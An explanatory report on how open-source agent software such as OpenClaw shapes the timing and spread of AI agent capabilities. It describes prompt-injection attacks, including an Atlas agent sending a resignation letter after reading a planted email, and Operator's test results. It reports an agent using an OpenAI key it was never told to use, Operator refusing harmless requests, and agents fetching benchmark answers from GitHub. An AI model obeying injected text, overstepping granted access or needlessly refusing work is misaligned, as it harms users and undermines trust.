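# How open-source projects shape the timing and diffusion of AI agent capabilities

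## What an AI agent is made of and what a developer can hold back

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps towards a goal. A chatbot can explain how to cancel a subscription, while an agent can open the website and cancel it. Most agents on the market are recent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents, 24 of which launched or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

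Companies build most of the well-known agents, but independent programmers also publish agent software that anyone can download and modify. Some of this software has offered abilities that companies had not yet released, or had released only in limited form. How much this matters depends on which part of an agent a company withholds and whether outsiders can build that part.

### Sorting an inbox, part by part

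Suppose a user wants an agent to go through her email every morning, archive the newsletters, draft replies to anything urgent and send her a short summary.

The language model takes in text and produces text, and on its own it cannot open a mailbox. Everything that connects it to the mailbox belongs to the scaffold, the software around the model (some papers call it a harness). *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical scaffold works. The scaffold first assembles a long prompt from standing instructions, the user's request, notes from earlier sessions and a description of each available tool, then sends it to the model. The model's output contains a request in a fixed format, for instance to fetch the unread messages. The scaffold runs that request, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model,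 whose next output may be a request to archive message 14. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as complete or the scaffold reaches a preset limit on steps.

Tools are the programs that the scaffold runs on the model's behalf, such as "list messages" or "send email". A skill is a shareable package of instructions and code that an agent can use to do a particular job. An inbox skill might specify which senders count as urgent and which mail tools to use for them. The model still selects the tools at each step, and Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can therefore lead to different actions on different occasions.

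An agent's memory is usually simple. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, it consists of text files. If the user mentions that her landlord's emails always matter, the scaffold saves a note and pastes it into later prompts. A model can only take in so much text at once, so the scaffold condenses these notes from time to time. A mistake that survives the condensing can affect the agent's behaviour for weeks. The scheduler is a timer that starts the job at seven each morning, whether or not the user is awake.

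Permissions determine which accounts, files and commands the agent may use. The user might let it read and archive mail but require her approval before it sends anything. That rule is more reliable if the scaffold's code enforces it, because the code blocks the sending tool whatever the model produces. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never send without asking", is just more text that influences the model's output, and later text can override it.

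Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent obeys the attacker. Email makes this a practical concern because anyone can put text into someone else's inbox. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated testing found in Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The test system planted an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read that email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

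### Open software and open models

"Open" can describe an agent's software or its model. Open-source agent software is a scaffold whose code anyone may read, run and change, whichever model it calls. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run without its developer's permission. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service.

OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, does not include a model. The reporter who installed it for Scientific American's *OpenClaw* chose Anthropic's Claude to run it, and could have chosen ChatGPT. Models are rarely fully open source. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the label normally implies a permissive licence and the release of training code and data as well as weights. Meta's Llama models have downloadable weights but a restrictive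 licence and no training code, so "open-weight" describes them better.

A scaffold and a model can each be open or closed, which gives four combinations.

| Scaffold | Model | Example | Who can monitor use | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | ChatGPT Agent | The company or companies running the two parts | The same companies |
| Open | Closed | OpenClaw calling Claude | The model's developer, from the requests it receives | The model's developer, until the user switches models |
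| Closed | Open-weight | A firm's email assistant built on a downloaded model | The firm selling the assistant | That firm, for its own product only |
| Open | Open-weight | OpenClaw with a model on the user's own computer | The user | The user |

Most agent products are still fully closed. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of their 30 agents were closed, while seven, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, had open scaffolds. Nearly all 30 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an agent with an open scaffold often still depends on a company that can refuse to serve it. Even a closed product may involve more than one company. The business-software firm HubSpot runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models, and its customers configure them, so no single party can see the whole system.

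When an open scaffold calls a closed model, the model's developer can still see much of what the agent does. The scaffold runs on the user's machine, but each turn of the loop sends earlier tool results back to the model. This is a form of structured access, a term coined by the researcher Toby Shevlane. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises structured access as offering a capability through an interface where the developer can set rules, monitor use and revoke access. Revocation is the weak point, because the user keeps the scaffold and can connect it to another supplier's model.

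With open weights, the original developer loses even that. Bengio and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies of a model, which deters casual users, but that nobody can recall the copies people already have. Licence terms do not help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence. Some oversight survives because many people will run an open-weight model on a rented server or through someone else's product. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy such models as the main remaining points of control. Neither has control over someone who runs both parts on their own hardware.

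### What a developer can withhold

A developer can withhold the model itself. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model only to a small group of large technology firms and other organisations, warning that it could be used in cyberattacks if software makers had no chance to test their defences first.

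A developer can also release a model and withhold a product feature built on it. For example, the public might have had a model for a year while the company's overnight email assistant, which uses the same model, stays unreleased. Sometimes the finished feature is already on customers' computers but turned off by a switch in the code called a feature flag. Staufer and colleagues observe that many agents came out well after the models they are built on.

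Finally, a developer can release the product but restrict its permissions. Atlas has a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user alert while the agent operates on sensitive sites, according to Fortune (2025). Atlas is also designed to ask for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email. Among other companies' products, some command-line agents ask before every file edit or command, while some browser agents ask only at steps such as logins and payments.

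These categories can overlap, as when a developer releases a model but withholds some of its uses. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it routes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Open-source developers can undo some of these restrictions far more easily than others. If a company holds back a feature, any competent programmer with paid access to the model can try to write it. If a company restricts permissions, a user can install an open scaffold and give it access to every account she has. A withheld model is harder to replace, because agent software can't supply the missing weights, so somebody has to train a model of similar ability or steal the original.

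### Why companies wait

Safety is the reason companies give most prominently for holding something back, as in the Mythos case. They have several other reasons, which often favor the same decision.

An agent acts in its user's name on other people's websites, which exposes its maker to legal claims. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Agents also fail often. In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) gave 100 tasks to OpenClaw and to a smaller open-source agent, NanoBot. OpenClaw fully completed 31% and NanoBot 25%. Each agent tried each task once, and the records lack full details of the model settings, so these figures describe two particular set-ups and are weak evidence about the best agents available. Still, a company whose email assistant performed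 at that level would have good reason to delay its release even if the company saw no danger in it.

One participant in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) predicted that companies would keep their largest models to themselves, partly because serving them to the public is uneconomical and partly because of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. These are forecasts and do not establish what any company has done.

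An unreleased system was therefore not necessarily held back for safety. It may be unfinished or too expensive to run. Developers also seem to routinely use models internally before launch. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that appear to have been used this way. A gap between staff access and public release is consistent with every motive above. A public warning that names a specific danger is better evidence of a safety motive, particularly if the terms of release fit the danger, as they did when Anthropic gave Mythos to companies that could use it to repair their own software. Even then, motives can be mixed. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 refuses requests related to distillation as well as those on biology and chemistry, and blocking distillation protects Anthropic's business whether or not it also improves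 safety.

### Terms for ability and its spread

Outsiders may also find that a released model can do more than its developer's product suggests. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it already can. A model that miscounts the unpaid invoices in 400 emails may count them correctly once it has a tool for running code. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites the testing organisation Apollo Research for the general pattern that models which fail a test with no tools or scaffold often pass it with better support. A claim that a model "cannot" do something is therefore incomplete unless it describes the set-up.

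Capability overhang is the gap between what existing models could do with better software and what people use them to do. If a model could manage a whole inbox but people only ask it to polish single emails, the difference is overhang. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it slightly differently, centring on typical users, and tries to measure it by counting the text that models generate while reasoning. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, models generated seven times as much of this text for a user at the 95th percentile as for the median user.

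That is a rough measure, as OpenAI acknowledges. It records how much effort the model spent, and simple questions need little. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), is more sceptical. He suspects that talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid admitting that the product does not meet a clear need. Heavy users show that more intensive use is possible, but the sevenfold figure does not measure how much of the gap better software would close.

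Diffusion is the spread of an ability from its first developer to other developers and users. For example, Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to tools, and 20 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined now support it.

Lag is the time between a closed system reaching a level of performance and an open one matching it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 on several tests. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

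## How agent software brings out abilities a model already has

If a company withholds its scaffold, outside programmers can write their own, but how much they can achieve depends on how far software alone can raise a model's performance. In 2024, a well-designed scaffold could multiply the number of programming tasks a model completed. By 2026, several leading coding scaffolds scored about the same when they ran the same model, and they differed more in cost. The choice of scaffold could still make a large difference on other kinds of task.

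### How a scaffold raises performance

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in an accounting program. A model without tools has to produce the corrected code in one attempt, from the bug report and whatever code fits in the prompt. A scaffold that can run commands lets the model search the code, change a file and run the program. If the program crashes, the scaffold adds the error message to the prompt, and the model can correct the mistake in its next output.

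An agent's performance depends partly on how its tools are designed. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaffold that gave GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, special commands for searching, viewing and editing code. If an edit contained a syntax error, the scaffold discarded it and showed the model the error. The agent solved 18.0% of a set of 300 real bug reports with the editing command and 10.3% without it. One version of the search command made the agent perform worse. It displayed results one at a time, and the agent tended to page through all of them, sometimes until it had used up its budget. With that version it solved 12.0% of the tasks, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search command.

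A scaffold can also make several attempts and keep the best one. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and five attempts, that is 83%. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same tasks and the scaffold needs some way to recognise the successful attempt.

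Programming suits this method because tests can reject many wrong answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds and found that agents that tested their work after the last edit had roughly double the odds of solving the task. This is only a correlation, and agents may be more likely to run a final test when they already have a plausible fix. Persistence without a good check seems to help less, since the median failed run generated 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one.

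Some scaffolds divide the work among several copies of a model. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a design in which a planner splits up the task, an actor uses the tools and a rater reviews the progress. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, 57% of this design's attempts that hit a tool error still ended in a correct answer, compared with 38% for a plain loop. The rater may have caught some of the errors, but Starace did not test that explanation.

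### Choosing a baseline

The gain from a scaffold is the model's score with that scaffold minus the same model's score with a plain baseline:

gain = score(model with scaffold) − score(model with plain baseline)

The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on the same 300 tasks in three simpler set-ups, and SWE-agent's score of 18.0% is a different gain over each.

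| Baseline | Tasks solved | SWE-agent's gain | Average model cost of a solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant files in the prompt, one answer, no tools | 2.7% | 15.3 points | $0.13 |
| Plain command line | 7.3% | 10.7 points | $0.79 |
| Plain command line, with a worked example in the prompt | 11.0% | 7.0 points | $1.46 |

More than half of SWE-agent's 15-point gain came from letting the model run commands, which any competent programmer could have set up. The special tools accounted for the remaining 7 points. SWE-agent cost $1.67 per solved task.

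The same group later released mini-SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold with a core of about 100 lines of code and the command line as its only tool. SWE-bench, the benchmark that supplied the 300 tasks, now has a "Bash Only" leaderboard that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent. This provides a standard baseline for comparing models, although they are still tested with a scaffold, even if a minimal one.

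A measured gain can also come from chance or from the agent looking up the answer. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten runs of the same set-up produced scores up to 6 points apart. Liu and Han also had to discard their own early runs because, in 71% of the trials with two families of models, the agent had used its web access to fetch the published fix from GitHub.

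A poor connection between scaffold and test can lower scores even more. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) first had OpenClaw write its fixes in the exact format the test required. It solved 19.3% of the tasks, largely because formatting problems kept the test software from applying 69% of the fixes. When OpenClaw edited the files directly and the test software collected the changes, its score with the same model rose to 71.2%.

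### Compute-equivalent gain

Score gains on different tests are hard to compare because five points in mathematics may represent more or less progress than five points in web research. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would have raised the score by the same amount.

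To calculate the compute-equivalent gain, a researcher measures a model's score before and after adding an improvement, such as a scaffold. The researcher then estimates how much training computation a model of the same family would need to reach the new score without the improvement. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is this estimate and C is the computation used to train the original model. If a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and an unassisted model would need five times the training computation to reach 55%, the gain is 5.

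Davidson and colleagues could usually give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned (trained further) to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20.

Toolformer fine-tunes the model, so it does not isolate the effect of software. LATS comes closer because it is a scaffold that searches through possible solutions without further training. It raised scores on a test of short programming problems by more than 10 points, but used about 80 times as much computation. That may be acceptable for a single important problem but far too expensive for a product with millions of users.

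These figures are rough, since Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Better performance on one test also does not make a model as useful overall as one given five or ten times as much training. Their cost comparison will probably hold up better. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and a scaffold like LATS required no extra training, so many people who could not afford to train a leading model could still improve one.

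### Comparisons that keep the model fixed

METR, a research organisation, measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the agent completes about half the time. It normally uses two general scaffolds of its own. Sceptics suspected that AI companies' polished coding products would do much better, so a METR researcher compared those products with METR's scaffolds.

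METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. It also tested GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and has copies of the model rate them. To estimate the role of chance, the researcher recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

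The test may understate what the companies' products can do. They are mostly meant for people who check the work as it proceeds, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was present. METR also used the general GPT-5 model, and a version specialised for Codex might have done better. However, quadrupling the amount of text that Claude Code could process barely changed its preliminary result.

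Liu and Han ran a larger comparison, testing seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. On 45 especially hard programming tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Rerunning the same model in the same scaffold also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points between two scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons.

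Some pairings of scaffold and model did affect scores. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, perhaps because it did not resume responses that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. A developer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have misjudged how well it works with the other.

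Cost varied more consistently between scaffolds than success did. With one model, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, but the number of tasks solved did not detectably differ. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the amount of text processed per solved task varied fortyfold, while success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. Part of the cost comes from text that the scaffold resends at every step. Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions run to about 16,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

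Two other studies found much larger gaps in success rates. Zheng and colleagues compared seven scaffolds with three models, running each combination three times on 350 programming tasks. The best and worst scaffolds were 10 points apart with two of the models and 24 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest of the three. GenericAgent scored lowest with every model and was also the cheapest to run. Without it and one of its variants, the gaps shrink to between 4 and 10 points, so much of the difference comes from one unusually low-cost design.

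Starace's study of general assistant tasks found the largest effect with a leading model. On the harder GAIA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes attempts that a software fault disrupted, and counting those as failures halves it. The plain loop also had different tools, so the gap reflects the tools as well as the division of labour. Starace switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning to save money, so the planner may have helped more than it otherwise would.

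The coding results are more reliable because Liu and Han measured how much identical runs varied. These results apply to mature scaffolds that already give the model a working command line, and do not show that scaffolds are interchangeable for research, office work or personal assistance.

### A worked example: Fugu Ultra

The Tokyo company Sakana AI released Fugu Ultra in June 2026, after US export controls had cut off two Anthropic models. It promoted the product partly as protection against losing access to a single supplier. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes the system as a language model trained to call other models, check their work and combine the results. The company based this commercial product on two published research papers about systems called Trinity and Conductor. Because Sakana trained the coordinating model, Fugu Ultra's gains do not come from ordinary software alone.

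Fugu Ultra draws on several models, so the hardest baseline to beat is the best single model on each test. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) gives scores for three of those models on 11 tests. Fugu Ultra beat the best of the three on seven tests, tied on one and scored lower on three.

| Test | Kind of task | Fugu Ultra | Best single model | Difference |
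|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changing real software | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | +4.5 |
| TerminalBench 2.1 | Working through a command line | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT 5.5) | +3.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) | +0.2 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | −0.2 |
| MRCRv2 | Retrieving details from long texts | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT 5.5) | −1.2 |

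A coordinator can help most when a task has several stages and the results of each can be checked. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, one model can propose a change and another can look for mistakes in it. A coordinator can do less with an exam question, because passing it between models will not supply knowledge that none of them has. For retrieval from a long text, one model that can read the whole text may already do nearly as well as possible, and every handover risks losing a detail. These explanations are plausible, but they do not fit every result. On SciCode, which is also a programming test, Fugu Ultra scored below both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sakana's faster version, Fugu.

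Even the 4.5-point gain may partly reflect extra computation. If Fugu Ultra used three times as much computation as Opus 4.8 on each task, a fair comparison would let Opus 4.8 make three attempts and use tests to choose among them, which might shrink or eliminate the gain. Sakana's announcement doesn't compare the systems at equal computation, and some of its baseline scores come from the model providers, who may have used different scaffolds.

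Price is an imperfect measure of computation, because a company can sell at a loss or a large markup. *Fugu blends models task by task* lists Fugu Ultra at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, including all the models it calls. Early users had mixed experiences. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick reported that his usual coding tests took 30 minutes. Another user asked Fugu Ultra and Opus 4.8 to recreate a simple video game. Fugu Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, although he preferred Opus's version. These are single trials, but they suggest that coordinating several models does not always cost more than letting one model work for a long time.

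### Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and the threshold explanation

Software for agents existed well before models could use it reliably. In spring 2023, the open-source project Auto-GPT ran GPT-4 in a loop so it could set itself subtasks and work through them. BabyAGI, another open-source project from that spring, kept a task list that the model extended and reordered as it worked. Both attracted enormous attention. According to Leonis Newsletter's *OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect*, an essay from a venture capital firm, Auto-GPT's agents got stuck in loops, ran up large bills and needed constant supervision. Most users soon gave up on it.

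Better software would have helped, but probably not enough. A year later, GPT-4 Turbo still failed 82% of 300 programming tasks, even with SWE-agent's purpose-built tools. Small error rates compound over a long job. If an agent completes each step correctly 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time.

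The Leonis essay attributes Auto-GPT's decline to the lack of a stable, easy-to-use product, and warns that OpenClaw could decline for the same reason. It says each project arrived because a model had crossed a threshold of ability. That model was GPT-4 for Auto-GPT and mainly Claude Opus 4.5 for OpenClaw. Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, could plan, use tools and recover from errors without constantly failing.

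Some evidence supports a version of this view. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent's score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5, both 2025 models. The scaffold was minimal in both cases, so the models account for most of the improvement. According to the Leonis essay, Claude Code users also began using it for everyday jobs such as organising folders after Opus 4.5 came out. If people found new uses for a different scaffold at the same time, OpenClaw's design cannot be the whole explanation.

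The evidence for a sudden jump in ability is weaker. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, puts Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours. A trend like that has no single date when agents start to work. Steady progress can still make agents useful fairly suddenly, as the 20-step example shows, but this will happen at different times for different jobs.

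A direct test would run OpenClaw on the same everyday tasks with models from before and after late 2025. Zheng and colleagues come closest. They found that OpenClaw's scores ranged from 60.9% to 79.8% across three models, but they tested programming and did not include an early-2025 model. The threshold explanation also does not easily explain why OpenClaw took off when other scaffolds could call Opus 4.5 too. OpenClaw could wake itself on a timer, accept instructions through ordinary messaging apps and act with broad access to the user's computer. Those features made it attractive but did not necessarily make it more accurate.

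OpenClaw's reliability remained limited. In the comparison by Salman and colleagues, its six-point lead over the much smaller NanoBot could have been due to chance. On the tasks with detailed measurements, OpenClaw typically took about three times as long as NanoBot and used 19 times as much memory. Better models were probably necessary for OpenClaw's success, but its popularity is not good evidence that agents had become reliable.

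### Whether scaffold gains are shrinking

Companies increasingly train models on agent work, including using tools and correcting errors. If that training succeeds, a scaffold should have less to add. SWE-agent's developers believe this has happened in programming. In their description of mini-SWE-agent, they say that much of the special tooling they built in 2024 is no longer necessary, and they report a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks screened by people.

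Liu and Han found something similar with Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 usually solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks, which left room for a better scaffold to raise the score. Its score stayed within one task of that whether they removed the file-editing tools, removed the command line or went back to a year-old version of Claude Code. In 2024, removing the editing command from SWE-agent had lowered its score with GPT-4 Turbo by almost 8 points.

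The trend may not hold outside programming. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. The three Claude models followed that pattern on the easier GAIA questions once faulty attempts were excluded, but not on the harder ones, where Opus, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap. This may be because a strong model can carry out a good plan that a weaker one cannot follow. The comparison covers only three Claude models, with reasoning switched off and different tools in the plain loop, so it gives more reason to doubt the trend than to believe the opposite.

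Shrinking gains in test scores also don't reflect tasks that a plain loop cannot start. No model, however capable, can check an inbox at seven each morning without a timer and access to the account. An open-source developer can add both without improving the model's score on any benchmark.

Training could eventually favour the companies' own scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another. If leading models became equally specialised, an open scaffold calling a closed model would perform worse than the company's own product. Claude Opus 5.5 showed little sign of this, solving 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

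## Releasing the personal agent that companies had delayed

By late 2025, anyone could buy the parts of a personal agent: capable models and software that let those models run commands on a computer. In November of that year, Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had sold his software company, connected such an agent to WhatsApp and published the code, which later became OpenClaw. OpenAI, by contrast, had reportedly delayed its first agent, Operator, because attackers might hijack it. Companies had already released most of the abilities that OpenClaw offered, but had mainly withheld the freedom to use them with broad permissions and without supervision.

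### OpenAI's slow release of Operator

OpenAI released Operator, a web agent, on 23 January 2025 after long development. Its model looked at screenshots of a web browser, then clicked and typed as a person would, for example to order groceries. Before OpenAI announced a release date, Freethink relayed a report that the company had spent more than a year on two agents, one for web tasks and one that could work with the apps on a user's own device.

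Anthropic moved sooner, releasing a feature called computer use in October 2024, though only to developers, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*. In January 2025, an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024) cited the technology news site The Information, which attributed Operator's apparent delay to worries about prompt injection. Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* retells the site's example of a shopping agent that lands on a malicious page telling it to log in to the user's email and steal her card details. Some OpenAI employees reportedly found Anthropic's attitude "laissez faire", since it acknowledged the danger and mostly just advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, criticised the release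 and said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same.

These accounts come from unnamed employees and from an executive talking about a competitor. The length of the delay is unclear. In November 2024, The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI planned to launch Operator in January, which it did. Any delay therefore happened before November or was relative to an earlier internal target. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Operator might take over your PC soon* (2025) claimed only that safety testing had contributed to Operator's long development.

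OpenAI's own tests gave it reason for concern. *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the model made 13 mistakes on 100 everyday tasks when tested without safeguards. Eight were easy to undo, but five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. At that rate, a user who assigned ten tasks a day would face a serious mistake about every two days. OpenAI estimated that asking the user to confirm important actions cut the risk by about 90%. If that estimate also holds for serious mistakes, the same user would face one about every 20 days.

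OpenAI also assembled 31 prompt injections that had worked on earlier versions of the model. With no defences, the model was susceptible to 62% of them, and the version released at launch was susceptible to 23%. These were deliberately hard cases, and OpenAI judged only one of the remaining failures to be truly concerning. A separate monitor that pauses the agent when it detects an attack caught 76 of 77 test attacks.

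Operator came with tight restrictions. OpenAI first offered it to subscribers paying $200 a month and ran it in a cloud browser (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Operator*). It was supposed to ask before sending an email or completing a purchase. It refused banking tasks, and on email sites it stopped working if the user became inactive or left the page. It also refused many harmless requests. In a standard test, it avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI built it on.

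Perhaps few people missed having a personal agent while companies delayed releasing one. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) noted that every task in the launch demonstrations was already easy to do without an agent.

### From a WhatsApp relay to OpenClaw

Steinberger had wanted a personal assistant since April 2025. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he recalls loading his WhatsApp messages into a model and asking it what made a friendship meaningful. He liked the answers but assumed the AI companies would all build such assistants, so he moved on to other projects. By November he was annoyed that one still did not exist.

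He built the first version in about an hour. It relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, for nearly all the work. It passed each incoming WhatsApp message to Claude Code and sent the answer back to WhatsApp.

On a trip to Marrakesh soon afterwards, Steinberger absent-mindedly sent the agent a voice message, although he had only built support for text and images. The agent inspected the unlabelled file, recognised the audio format and converted it. It then found an OpenAI access key on his computer and used it to send the recording to OpenAI for transcription. This impressed him, and it shows how resourceful an existing commercial agent could be with open permissions, but the agent had also used a credential that nobody had told it to use.

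The project's early history is easy to date because Git, which stores its code, records every saved change, or commit. Willison (2026) used this record to trace how the title of the project's front page changed. His figures for mid-February include GitHub stars, which are users' bookmarks and do not measure how many people installed the project.

| Date | Project name or milestone |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | First commit, under the name Warelay, described as a WhatsApp relay |
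| 3 December 2025 | Clawdis |
| 19 December 2025 | Still Clawdis, now described as a "Personal AI Assistant" |
| 4 January 2026 | Clawdbot |
| 27 January 2026 | Moltbot |
| 30 January 2026 | OpenClaw |
| 15 February 2026 | 10,000 commits, 600 contributors and 196,000 stars |

Willison's February post gave 25 November as the date of the first commit, but the Git history shows 24 November. Git takes its timestamps from the programmer's own computer, so they can be altered. They are still better evidence than people's memories, especially for a project that changed its name so often.

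The last two name changes followed a complaint from Anthropic, which thought "Clawd" was too close to "Claude". Steinberger describes the company's emails as friendly but insistent, and says he nearly deleted the project because of the strain of finding a new name.

Steinberger made more than 6,600 commits in January alone, though that figure is better evidence of speed than of quality. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that the output might look like a company's but was "one dude sitting at home having fun". He usually ran between four and ten coding agents at once, and OpenAI's Codex wrote most of the code. A lone volunteer could work at this pace partly because the AI companies were already selling coding agents.

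### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's own machine. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes how the gateway stays connected to the user's accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other messaging services. A user who remembers a bill while on a train can message her agent as she would a friend: "Find the boiler invoice and send it to my landlord."

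The gateway receives the message and starts the agent's loop. OpenClaw stores its memory files on the user's own machine. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, reports that Steinberger chose this "local-first" design so that people would not have to lock their personal data in a company's cloud. If the model is closed, the design offers less privacy than its name suggests, because the model's developer still receives the prompts.

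The model can call the scaffold's tools to find the invoice. Willison asked his installation to list its tools, which included ones for reading and editing files, searching the web, operating a browser and running shell commands. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, so an agent with this tool can do most of what the user could do at her keyboard. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw as running directly on the computer with the same disk access as the user and no strict isolation. Cautious users could isolate it themselves, as Willison did by running his copy in Docker, which confines a program to its own compartment. When the agent finishes, the gateway sends its reply through the same messaging app.

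The agent can also start work without a message. A feature called the heartbeat wakes it at regular intervals. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) gives the default in early January as every 30 minutes. Each time, the scaffold sends the model a short prompt to read a checklist file if there is one, consider any unfinished tasks and sometimes check on the user during the day. If the landlord has asked for a clearer copy, the agent can notice and deal with it while the user is still travelling. Separate timers start jobs that must run at a fixed hour. The user can also connect her phone to the gateway, which can give the agent access to the phone's camera and location.

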